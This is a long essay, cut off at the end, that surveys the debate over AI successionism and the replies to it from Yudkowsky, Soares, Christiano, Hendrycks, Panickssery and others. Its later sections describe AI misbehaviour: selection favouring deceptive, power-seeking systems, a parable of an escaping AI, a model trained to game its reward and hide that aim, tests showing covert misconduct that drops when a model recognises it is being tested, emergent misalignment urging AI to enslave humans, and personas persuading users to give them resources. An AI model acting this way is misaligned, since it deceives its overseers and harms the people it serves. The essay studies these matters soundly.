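The blogger's explanation starts with San Francisco, arguing that humanity looks its worst there, with addicts in the streets and an incapable local government, while the driverless cars and the scenery are splendid. Someone who generalises from this may conclude that people need replacing. The blogger adds that most of the city's subcultures have a narrow idea of what is valuable, such as pure intellect, pleasure or closeness to money.

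The next influence is a habit of trusting procedures over people. When a person in charge does something bad, a society can look for a better person or write a rule, and the blogger thinks Western institutions now nearly always write a rule. Examples include ethics boards for medical studies and strict rules on government purchasing. An official who follows the procedure cannot be blamed for the result. Obeying an AI would be the last step, because it would relieve people of responsibility for every decision.

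The blogger thinks the view's deepest source is a reverence for mathematics, which the essays call "neo-Pythagoreanism" after the ancient Greek cult of number. A gifted child finds mathematics and programming easier to make sense of than people, and mastering them brings praise and power over the physical world. As an adult, she may come to expect that whatever is good must also exist in some purer form, independent of human bodies. The blogger admits to feeling this attraction but replies with David Hume's point that facts about how the world works do not settle what anyone ought to value.

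Finally, successionists draw on a long tradition of moral abstraction. Early Christians valued this world little compared with the glory of God, and utilitarians set aside old prohibitions in favour of raw experience. Campaigners for women's rights, racial equality and animal welfare asked people to look past visible differences to something more general that all the victims shared. The blogger regards these campaigns as great achievements but thinks successionists have taken abstraction too far, until nothing particular to human beings is left.

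Parts of this convincingly describe an audience, but they explain the leading figures poorly. Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, Land in Warwick and Shanghai, and Sutton works in Alberta, so San Francisco did not make them successionists. The account of bureaucracy fits Teslo's resigned engineer better than Verdon or Andreessen, who loathe official procedures.

A love of mathematics and abstract ethics is also a limited explanation for successionism because opponents share it. The blogger says Yudkowsky responds to the power of mathematics by trying to master it, while a successionist submits to it. Singer's ethics is as abstract as anyone's, yet he would accept the end of humanity only to prevent something terrible. The shared background may explain why both sides find the question gripping, but it doesn't explain why they answer it differently.

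### Turning the explanation around

Neither explanation shows that successionism is false, since a comforting belief can still be correct. Kulveit sets the question of truth aside at the outset, although he believes the view is "both false and dangerous" and lists moral objections to it in an appendix. But if people near the laboratories adopt the view because it eases their consciences, its popularity there would not be evidence that the people who know AI best have seen something others have missed.

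The same reasoning applies to fear of AI. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* wondered whether being almost certain of doom was the comfortable belief for him, because more bad news could hardly hurt and, if he failed to prevent the disaster, he had probably never had much chance. Another cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they know a hugely important secret. Hanson traces fear of AI to the habit of treating outsiders as enemies. Kulveit advises readers to pause when a neat answer casts them as heroes, and this applies equally to people who believe they are saving the world from AI.

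Richard Ngo made this point most sharply in the comments, writing that a very similar essay could be written about AI safety instead of successionism, and that it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He saw Kulveit's essay as a new weapon in a conflict between two camps that had long been psychoanalyzing each other. He would have preferred a neutral account of how ideologies spread, with the rebuttal in a separate post. Kulveit conceded that he should have used several ideologies as examples, and said he also had notes on the appeal of AI doom.

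He said he chose to examine successionism because it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and because almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discussed. He concluded that something other than its merits must explain its spread. This argument is reasonable for slogans on social media but weaker against Shiller, a philosopher who reached his conclusion by explicit steps that a critic can accept or reject one at a time.

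Some readers doubted the mechanism. One thought that most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness, because their faith in progress kept them from taking the dangers seriously. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among AI builders who think the risk is high, since they have more to explain away, whereas his critic's view implies the opposite. A survey like that of Grace and colleagues could test this if it added a question on acceptability to the one on probability and asked the same people both.

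Another reader compared succession to death, which people deal with by accepting it, not thinking about it, or deciding that it gives life meaning. Kulveit had focused on people who find something noble in succession, but this reader expected plain acceptance to be more common. Teslo's engineer is an example of such acceptance, since he did not think he was a hero and seemed to get no joy from the future he was building.

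The comments also supported Ngo's worry about escalation. One reader turned Kulveit's counter-arguments into slogans, including "IQ before AI" and "AI replacement betrays humanity". After reading Ngo's comment, the same reader felt bad about "manufacturing ammunition". Another commenter asked why, arguing that survival meant winning and winning required good ammunition. A third warned that catchy phrases polarise people. This commenter pointed out that bakers have never needed a slogan to assure customers that there is no anthrax in the bread, and suggested building trustworthy institutions instead.

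## The reply that a good successor will not come by default

Several of successionism's best-known opponents agree that a universe full of strange artificial minds could be wonderful, and they do not argue that only humans matter. They deny that people will get such a universe by building a superintelligence and letting it do as it likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done the most to spread this reply, held something close to the successionist view himself as a teenager.

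### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1996 Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever cleverer machines, and decided at once to spend his life bringing one about. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that when someone asked how he knew the result would be moral, he thought it obvious that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality", because he had used his intelligence to build his own ethics. In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay from that period, he wrote that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that later problems were not for humans to solve.

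*Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 message to the extropians' mailing list that appears to be Yudkowsky's, divides all thinkers into "rocks, mortals, and Post-Singularity Entities" and calls it silly to rank the mortals. The following March, another member of the list wanted a spacecraft that could carry some people to safety when the trouble started. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that the chance of some humans transcending while others died was "effectively zero" and added, "We're all in this together." This is milder than the essay, because it rules out a private escape without ranking superintelligence above human survival.

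The ranking is clearest in an argument that Yudkowsky says he made in 1997 and that he set out again in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, nothing anyone does is right or wrong, so that case drops out of the calculation.
3. If it has one, humans have failed to find it for thousands of years, and a superintelligence could.
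4. People should therefore build a superintelligence as fast as they can.
5. If it wipes out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do.

The last step leaves out a third case, in which there is a right thing to do and the superintelligence does something else. Yudkowsky missed it because he assumed that any mind that understood "should" would be moved to act on it. He now thinks that a machine could know exactly what people mean by "right" and remain unmoved, much as an atheist can know what a religion forbids without feeling bound by it. He wrote this account from memory in 2008 and refused to reread his early work because it pained him, so the wording dates from then even if the reasoning is older.

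By 2001, Yudkowsky no longer treated benevolence as a by-product of intelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether creating an artificial mind would benefit the world at all, and described design features meant to make such a mind benevolent.

His reversal counts against successionists who expect a machine to be good because it is intelligent, but not against Faggella, who sets conditions a successor must meet, or Hanson, who expects machines to pick up their values from human culture.

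### What has to go right

Land rejected the orthogonality thesis because he thought intelligence would overcome arbitrary goals. The thesis is that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any final goal, good or bad, so it shows that a bad successor is possible but not that one is likely. To argue that one is likely, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, add four claims in various essays. The first is that a good future depends on several values at once. The second is that humans have those values because of their particular history, so other minds need not share them. The third is that developers do not know how to put them into a machine reliably. The fourth is that a superintelligence without them would take the available resources for its own purposes, leaving nobody able to repair the loss.

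In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) defends the first two of these. He claims that any future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly everything that humans value except the wish to avoid repetition. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time.

It can be rational for a machine to stop looking for new experiences and repeat the best one it has found. Suppose it scores its experiences out of ten and, after ten million trials, has found one that scores 9.99. A new experience can score at most a hundredth of a point higher, and nearly every one it tries will score lower. A mind that cares only about the score will search until it no longer expects to gain by searching, and then stop. Humans, by contrast, get bored and want something new even when it will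 probably be worse. Yudkowsky thinks that natural selection happened to give them this appetite and need not have done so.

How bad the loss would be depends on one's theory of value. A strict hedonist, for whom only pleasure counts, could regard Yudkowsky's example of a galaxy replaying one moment of bliss as a triumph. A hedonist should not mind his second example either, a mind that feels it is making discoveries and helping friends when it is doing neither. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but has no consciousness to enjoy them. Nearly everyone would count that as a total loss, although he says he is not sure such a mind is possible.

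Machines might also acquire something like boredom for a practical reason. Programs that generate text easily get stuck repeating a phrase, and an agent that keeps repeating the same steps won't finish its task, so developers have a strong incentive to train this habit out. But avoiding loops in order to finish a task is different from loving variety, and the aversion might lapse once the task was done.

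Another of Yudkowsky's posts, *In Praise of Boredom*, is less demanding than his talk of detailed inheritance. It names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. If an alien species had evolved only these, he writes, "we might even want to be friends".

A machine's chance of acquiring all the values a good future needs depends less on how many there are than on whether they come together. If there are ten and a machine has a 90% chance of acquiring each independently, it has only about a 35% chance of acquiring all ten. If all ten come from a single source, so that a machine tends to get all of them or none, the chance stays close to 90%. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009, when nobody was training powerful systems on most of what humans had written. The strongest objection to him today is that such training now provides a single source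 for these values.

### Whose values cosmopolitan values are

Opponents often take this argument as a demand that the future suit human tastes. Soares (2023) tries to correct that reading in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* with an example about ice cream. He prefers vanilla and doesn't care whether machines do, but he also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to get their alien satisfactions. Machines need to share only the second, inclusive wish, though he says it is still a human wish and is "not written in the stars".

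He illustrates this with a parable in which travellers from Earth meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones say they would like to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but will trade because the humans are too strong. The travellers ask whether sentient life doesn't naturally respect other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". The queen is conscious and has desires, but neither this nor the humans' goodwill towards her gives her any reason to wish them well.

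In his other parable, an engineer is reassured by the thought that an AI's goals will be complex. The AI escapes, burns the living world for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which no two speeches are alike, but it builds no audience because leaving one out is more efficient. The story is a reply to anyone who would judge a successor by how intricate or energetic its civilisation was, as Verdon does with the Kardashev scale. Complexity is not enough to make a civilisation good, just as an enormous variety of snowflakes does not give a snowstorm a good life.

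Yudkowsky and Soares answered Page and Sutton by name in an online supplement to their 2025 book. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and that freezing civilisation at twenty-first-century values would be "outright dystopian". This partly answers Hanson's complaint that worried people want to control their descendants for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their position to the paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society may destroy itself by tolerating those who would abolish tolerance. They argue that someone who wants many kinds of mind to flourish cannot give absolute power to a mind that wants only one thing. A diverse civilisation could later make room for such minds if they could not kill their neighbours.

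Some successionists expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to develop the better human traits because they are useful. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same supplement, replies that human curiosity involves a lot of specific machinery, including the fondness people feel when they see a raccoon investigating a bin. A machine can work out when information is worth gathering without feeling anything like this. *Losing the Future* adds that no known law ensures that training a powerful predictor will make it want a happy universe. Since no known law prevents this either, the claim is a better reason for serious doubt than for the near-certainty of disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

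### Alexander's two stories

Scott Alexander thinks Page and Musk may have disagreed because they were picturing different futures. His January 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten describes two. In one, machines with recognisable hopes live alongside people, some people and machines merge, and their descendants settle the galaxy, where they argue about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and destroys the records of human history to use their atoms. Alexander could side with Page in the first case and with Musk in the second, and he expects reality to fall somewhere between.

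He wants a successor to have consciousness, individuality and a love of art. These all belong to the first story, and he doubts that they will appear by themselves. Consciousness might arise from only a small subset of the useful ways to process information. Music seems to be an accident of how human brains developed, and optimising a machine hard for some other goal might remove anything similar.

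Alexander is most confident that merger will not rescue people by default. Surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants one. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a grandmaster working with an engine could beat an engine alone, but the human now adds nothing. Alexander expects people merged with AI to be useful for a similarly short period, which he thinks will end before anyone can do the surgery. The chess comparison is fair for competitive work, but it applies less to people who want to change themselves for their own sake and do not mind losing to a machine.

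Alexander adds that he would be most willing to accept successors who did not replace humanity by force. A reader who sets that condition aside still has to explain where the other qualities will come from. Alexander concludes that making a successor people could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one they could trust with decisions about humanity's fate.

### Christiano's question

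Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings, asked in 2018 when an AI that did not share its makers' goals would still be morally valuable. He thought this might be the most useful question in moral philosophy, because people have to answer it before they build such a machine.

He noted that many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever they choose. He blamed this on comparing AIs to children, and suggested that comparing them to a company is just as good. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something that had once been profit. The result could conceivably be valuable, but nobody would assume so. The example is more useful than the paperclip maximiser because companies exist, contain a lot of intelligence and already pursue goals that none of their employees would choose for the universe.

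Christiano allowed that an unaligned successor could be good. Researchers might, in principle, simulate a world until evolution produced a civilisation whose values nobody had designed, check that its members were decent, and then hand them the real world. Yet the example depends on the check, which exists to reject civilisations with bad values. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)*, a later discussion of his essay, reports that he still considered an aligned AI preferable. It also takes up his distinction between a being that deserves moral concern and one whose rule would be desirable. Pigs, for example, deserve not to suffer, but few people want them to decide the future of the galaxy.

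He has also criticised his own side, arguing in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that Soares was too sure that machines would care nothing for people. Humans care slightly about what cows want, even though cows have no power over them, and he saw no good reason to put the chance of similar weak kindness in a machine near zero. A very small amount could be enough to save people. If machines reached a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth of those stars would still be a hundred million.

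Soares answered that helping a weaker species well requires exactly the right kind of concern, and that a slightly different kind could horrify those it was meant to help. Another participant asked why a machine with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a later attempt to restart the debate, treats it as unresolved. Christiano himself put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, so his disagreement with Soares offers little comfort. Their disagreement also concerns whether people would survive, not whether the machines would do anything worthwhile with the other stars.

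Christiano thought that Soares had misread Hanson and Sutton too. In his summary, they accept that AIs will want different things from people, but think that preventing this by any means necessary would mean a slave society, and that sterile, repetitive futures are unrealistic. If that is right, the parables assume their conclusion by starting with a machine that wants something worthless.

### Selection without progress

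Moravec thought Darwinian competition would continue to advance intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts that AIs will evolve but regards this as the danger. His 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions under which any population evolves: its members vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them spread. AI systems meet all three because companies release many versions, build each on the last, and copy whatever succeeds.

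Hendrycks then asks which AI traits will succeed when companies and armies compete. He expects competition to favour systems that take over more human work, need less supervision, deceive when it helps them, and acquire power. A company that refused on principle to use such systems would lose business to one that used them. Kindness between animals evolved partly because relatives share genes and partly because animals return favours. But AIs would resemble one another more than they resembled people, and people would soon have few favours to offer them.

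Unlike the threat Yudkowsky describes, this one does not require any developer to fail. A laboratory might build a machine with excellent values, and less scrupulous machines might still displace it. Successionists who appeal to evolution cannot answer this threat, because they treat whatever wins as an advance. Hendrycks recommends resisting selection by designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they may do, and setting up institutions that reward cooperation.

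Selection can also work in people's favour. Wolves became dogs because people fed the ones they could live with, and customers have reasons to prefer an honest, pleasant assistant. But breeders could see how a dog behaved, while customers can select only for honesty they can detect. Customers' preferences will also count for less if AI agents come to do most of the buying and hiring.

### Values learned from human writing

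Barnett finds no obvious reason to prefer a human civilisation to an AI one, and he thinks his opponents rely on a caricature. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he writes that they imagine a paperclip maximiser, or a mind with alien or random preferences. He bases this partly on a poll of his Twitter followers, which is thin evidence about anyone else. But his reason for rejecting the caricature deserves an answer. Developers train today's systems on human language, and he expects even unaligned ones to "share human social and moral concepts" and to be conscious.

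Yudkowsky's 2009 argument needs revising here. He wrote as though a programmer would have to specify human values one by one and might leave one out. Language models learn concepts such as boredom and sympathy, along with thousands of subtler ones, without anyone listing them. But understanding a concept is different from caring about what it describes. A torturer and a nurse may understand pain equally well. MIRI's *The Problem*, from August 2025, similarly says that an AI can give the desired answers on an ethics test "without thereby having human values". Its examples came mostly from 2024 models, but later experiments bear on the same question.

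Human writing contains human vices too. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred what each model seemed to value. Larger models chose more consistently, as though they had real preferences. But some valued human lives differently by nationality, which no developer had intended and few people would defend. The exact rankings mean little, because answers to such forced choices can change with the wording. The study still suggests that a machine can inherit much from people without inheriting what they would endorse on reflection.

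Another experiment shows how easily training can disturb whatever a model has inherited. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives the user code with security flaws and does not disclose them. They reported in 2025, and in *Nature* in 2026, that the model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans. When the training examples included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security, the effect disappeared.

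Both sides can use this result. Narrow training changed the model's behaviour overall, which contradicts the idea that a mind could lose one value and keep the rest. Good traits may also come together, which would make them easier to instil than Yudkowsky feared. But the result also means that a small mistake in training can spoil them all, which the researchers had not expected.

### Whether anyone can check

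Developers have to check a successor's values as well as instill them, and researchers have made some progress on this. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, one group trained a model to exploit quirks in the program that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it did not belong. The group also trained the model to hide this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had access to neither the model's inner workings nor its training data, failed. So investigators can sometimes uncover a hidden goal, at least when they know there is one and the model is not much cleverer than they are.

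MIRI doubts that watching behaviour can ever settle the matter. It argues that no one can learn whether a candidate would abuse power by letting him rule in a board game while he knows he is being watched. Research by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025 gives this some support. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against secretly breaking instructions, and its rate of covert misconduct in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made misconduct rarer, so part of the improvement may disappear outside the tests.

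These experiments show that developers can shape a model's conduct more effectively than MIRI's pessimism suggests, but cannot yet tell how deep the shaping goes. That uncertainty may be tolerable in a chatbot, but it is harder to accept in a handover of the future, which would be permanent. The experiments do not show that machines left to themselves would create an empty universe, since they concern systems that people could still retrain, and a superintelligence might turn out better or worse.

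### What a worthy successor would require

Alignment covers two aims. One is to make an AI do what its operators want, which a worthy successor would not need to do for ever. Faggella's opponents want machines to obey, so someone who shares his hopes might think of alignment as their project. But the other aim is to give an AI the values its makers intend and confirm that it has them. Anyone who wants a successor to be conscious, curious or kind needs this as much as someone who wants a reliable servant does.

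Advocates of succession also have a reason to want an obedient AI first, because a gradual handover works only if the machine accepts correction. So Christiano's preference for an aligned AI makes sense even to someone who doesn't want humans to be in charge a thousand years from now.

But this route raises a moral problem if the machines can be wronged. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating the machines. Faggella requires the successor to be conscious, so tests, confinement and repeated retraining might harm it. Developers could do as much of the work as possible on systems that probably feel nothing, but they would then have to find out whether the same methods worked on a mind that could object to them.

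## The reply that humans may prefer their own and must consent

Even if developers solved all these problems and built a successor that was conscious, kind and wiser than anyone alive, some critics would still object to its replacing humanity. They argue that people are entitled to want humanity to continue simply because it is theirs, and that nobody may end it without their agreement. Someone can accept either claim without the other. For example, a person who would gladly make way for machines may still insist that the builders ask everyone else first.

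### Preferring one's own family

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery (2025) argues from her attachment to her family. Successionists usually ask her why value should depend on "biological meat-humans". She agrees that such a theory of value would be hard to defend, but says she doesn't hold it. She prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she objects to philosophies that would require her to ignore this preference.

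The comparison is well chosen because it grants that the newcomers are better. Most people would still refuse the exchange, without feeling they had to prove their families superior. But the example is persuasive partly because it involves violence, and killing or sterilising people is wrong whether or not anyone loves them. Suppose instead that the last members of a family happily decide to have no children, and kinder people later move into the house. The family's friends may find this sad, but few would call it wrong.

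Panickssery says biology has hardwired the preference in her. One reader replied that biology had also given him a strong urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he worked hard to suppress. The origin of a preference explains why someone has it but doesn't justify acting on it. A better defence is that people still endorse love of family when they think about it, and that it usually wrongs nobody. But a manager who gives her nephew a job that a stranger deserved does wrong the stranger. By the same test, people may refuse to let machines replace them, but they may not mistreat machines that can suffer.

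In the discussion, Panickssery added that she expects strangers to want the same right to favour their relatives, not to prefer her family to their own. She also expects them to share her wish for the human species to continue. Her position is therefore less self-centred than it first appears. Bernard Williams thought that being human was an ethical reason for concern, while Panickssery relies only on a preference that nearly everyone has and a rule that lets everyone act on it.

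Another reader asked whether by her "kind" she meant shared DNA, shared culture or an unbroken line of descent, and pointed out that her grandchildren might one day adopt a friendly alien. Someone else replied with a parody in which a sceptic refuses to let people prefer good things to bad ones until they have defined "good". The parody is fair, because people recognise their relatives without a theory of kinship. But the boundary of "kind" matters here because Moravec and Hanson count AIs among humanity's children. A family can adopt somebody unrelated, but the newcomer can't join just by claiming to belong already, so if humanity can adopt machines as its heirs, humanity has to make that decision.

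### Chimpanzees and llamas

Panickssery accepts very gradual change to humanity in which each generation comes from the last and approves of what follows. She compares this to the evolution of humans from apes, and contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. In both cases better creatures replace the original apes, but she approves only when those creatures are the apes' own descendants.

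Panickssery thinks she might accept a very fast simulation in which she and her family lived on as uploads and evolved, as long as it contained no errors and everyone in the chain had a full life, so speed isn't the difference. She values her children for themselves, not as a step towards grandchildren. She is less sure about editing her own genes one at a time until she had become her own remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could think about each change and endorse it.

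Approval is hard to use as a test because a change can alter the person who judges it. One reader recalled fighting for months in 2010 against changes that he fully endorsed in 2025. If people must approve beforehand, they will sometimes block changes they would later have welcomed, but if approval afterwards is enough, a process that rewrites people's values can produce its own approval. Relying on later approval is the worse mistake when the change is permanent, so it seems wise to ask the people who exist before each step, even though they will sometimes be too cautious.

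Panickssery makes one exception, which is that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor. She doesn't think the exception applies, because she considers the risk of extinction from AI low. A reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* turned this exception into a general argument. If there are many easy ways to destroy civilisation, people will find one sooner or later even without AI, whereas a powerful AI would at least be good at preserving itself. The choice would then be between a solar system with only machines and one with no intelligent life. This argument works only if humanity's chances on its own are very poor, and it leaves out the possibility that the AI would destroy a civilisation that might otherwise have survived.

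### The forest successionist

The essay series on the blog No Set Gauge defends attachment to the human world with a parable. A woman walking through a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones that will be greener and livelier. She says she likes real plants. When he asks what she likes about them, she mentions their smell, their variety, the insects and the rustling leaves. He promises more of each, calls her backward, and accuses her of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

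The walker cannot list everything she values in a forest, and the blogger thinks people are even less able to list what they value in love or happiness. A machine that increased everything on the list might destroy what the list left out. Yudkowsky also concludes that value is fragile, but he wants researchers to find a way to make machines value everything people care about. The blogger argues that the walker may turn the offer down without completing her list.

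One reader called this a straw man, because a plastic forest would obviously be worse. The reader pointed out that real forests are far from ideal. Loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on America's west coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader imagined a designed forest with redwood-sized trees, natural handholds for climbers, peaches, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, no ticks, and bears that never attack anyone. The reader would not want it everywhere, since variety is valuable too, but would happily give up many poorer forests for it.

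This is a good objection to the idea that whatever exists is better than anything people could design, but it is weaker support for successionism. In both versions of the story, someone walks through the new forest afterwards and can decide whether it is an improvement. Successionists want to replace the people who would make that judgment. People, unlike a forest, also have opinions about their future.

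Another reader rejected the blogger's division between human descendants as "us" and machines as "them". This reader felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs living then, and expected neither to share present-day values. Asked whether they would therefore toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, the reader replied that they planned to have no children, and that today's robots were not generally superior to babies and were probably not conscious.

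People can prefer their own kind even if few of them feel much for humans in the year 12,000. At 25 years a generation, 10,000 years is 400 generations, and parents in each need only care about their own children. Replacement would happen in a particular generation, and the people living then would lose the children or grandchildren they had hoped for.

The blogger's general remedy is "a certain territoriality". People may protect themselves, claim a slice of the universe and have goals "just because you have them", even if someone has supposedly proved that another use of their atoms would be better. The reader who designed the superforest thought this argument was self-defeating. If goals need no justification, the founders of AI companies could pursue theirs, and an AI could claim the whole universe. The strongest party, probably the AI, would then win. Even a rule against aggression might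 not help, because machines could push people aside by buying and selling without violating anyone's property rights.

The blogger can partly answer this by saying that a right to defend one's own territory doesn't include a right to invade other people's, so it doesn't entitle a developer to stake everyone's future on his own project. But this turns territoriality into a rule about what people owe each other, and the blogger then has to defend it with the kind of general reasoning it was meant to make unnecessary. If territoriality is only self-assertion, people have no grounds to complain when a stronger party asserts itself too.

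Scott Alexander relies openly on rights instead. On Astral Codex Ten, he imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would want to stop them. He doesn't think this would be prejudice, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to oppose their own destruction by English colonists. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any superiority, and that aliens who wanted to kill humanity would be less superior than they believed. The argument is convincing about invaders, but it leaves open what objection people could make to aliens who settled peacefully in Antarctica and gradually outnumbered and outbid everyone else.

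### Who has the right to decide

In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asks who has the authority to choose succession. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could bring succession about mainly by force or trickery, and neither would make it right. He adds that nobody alive has the moral right to choose extinction for all potential future humans, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to bring the present generation into being.

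The appeal to potential humans is the weakest part, because it conflicts with an argument that other opponents of succession make. A participant in the discussion of *Why I am not a successionist* argued that people do no wrong by not creating AIs, since beings that never exist have no wish to exist. Philosophers discuss this idea as part of the "procreation asymmetry". If it holds for AIs, it also holds for humans who are never conceived, so an opponent of succession cannot dismiss the claims of possible AIs while defending those of possible people. Appealing to the wishes of ancestors doesn't help much either, since many of them also wanted their descendants to keep their religion and obey their kings.

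Kulveit's argument doesn't depend on either group. About two billion people are under fifteen. They have the most to lose from a bad succession but can't vote on it, and very few voting-age adults have been able to vote on it either. A company that builds a successor without asking them is making a decision that is also theirs to make.

A successionist could reply that refusing to hand over power also decides for everyone, including people who would have welcomed the handover. But people can reverse a refusal later, unlike extinction. Those who want to go ahead therefore need a clearer mandate than those who want to wait, although waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured.

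Kulveit also accuses successionists of a "motte-and-bailey" argument, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the critic has gone. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be good, while the bold claim is that the succession likely to happen if nobody prevents it would be good. Faggella generally distinguishes the two claims, since he wants a worthy successor but distrusts the present race to build one, whereas the researcher at the New York meeting who was content for no humans to survive did not distinguish them.

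Kulveit accepts the modest claim that a future humanity might want some kind of handover, but he writes that individuals and societies could first become much wiser than they are. He considers a decision made then quite different from "handover to moloch", his term for letting destructive competition decide. One reader thought this conceded too much, because successionists would say it was all they had ever meant, and added that one can say of anything that future people might want it. The reader guessed that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered, even if somebody proved that human intelligence had reached its limit.

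The timing of consent matters too, because a machine could win people's approval by persuasion alone, as it could under Faggella's standard. Kulveit points out that some ChatGPT-4o personas have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though they had made little progress in moral philosophy. People would do better to decide before they have spent years talking to machines that stand to gain from their consent.

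### A slow and voluntary handover

Humans could consent to some forms of succession. Suppose couples everywhere freely decide to have one child each, perhaps because they enjoy the company of machines. Each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of eight billion would fall below one million after thirteen generations, or about 325 years. No one would have used force or lost a child they wanted. This is close to what Shiller proposed, and if people really want it, neither Panickssery's preference nor Kulveit's legitimacy argument is an objection to it.

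It is hard to know whether they want it. If couples have one child because machines have taken their jobs and outbid them for housing, they are responding to a change they never agreed to. Free choices can also add up to a result nobody chose, as with Moravec's cleaning robots. Consenting to each small step is not the same as consenting to the outcome, so people would also need a chance to decide on the outcome and the power to turn back before reaching it.

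No voting rule fits a decision to hand the world over to machines well. Unanimity would let one person in eight billion block it, while a simple majority would let 51% of people impose it on the other 49%. Majority rule is fair for ordinary policies partly because the losers can win the next election, but after a permanent handover later elections may not matter. A fair arrangement would have to let those who refuse go on living and raising children under their own government. As long as anyone wants that, machines could take over part of the world by consent, but they could not replace all of humanity that way.

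One reader of Panickssery's essay proposed such a division on a cosmic scale. Humans with ordinary hopes would get everything within a billion light years, including millions of galaxies, and people with transhumanist ambitions would get the rest. Others objected that ordinary people don't want to risk everything they care about for somebody else's small chance of utopia. Dividing territory also can't settle some disagreements. A person who thinks it wrong to let animals suffer won't be satisfied with a region full of vegans while animals suffer elsewhere.

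*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) offers a more detailed plan, in which people would gradually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about morality and revise their values when they find good arguments. Its author, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Before the handoff, the AIs would have to show that they weren't scheming, do philosophy better than the best humans, have coherent preferences, and prove themselves on smaller tasks such as running a company. Humans could keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources.

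Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that handing government to AI would disenfranchise people by arguing that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives, children cannot vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must help choose which treatments scientists develop. But voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up and get the vote, and patients can refuse treatment. A complete handover would remove these safeguards. An AI government that people could still dismiss would be much easier to justify, but it would not be a succession.

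One reader of the plan answered with a passage from the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi about a marsh pheasant that has to walk a hundred steps for a drink but would not choose to live in a cage, even if its keeper treated it like a king. Another reader thought people could have more freedom in their own lives under a benevolent ruler than most have now, since few people exercise any political power today. That may be true while the ruler stays benevolent, but political power is mostly useful when the ruler is no longer benevolent.

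### What people would owe the machines

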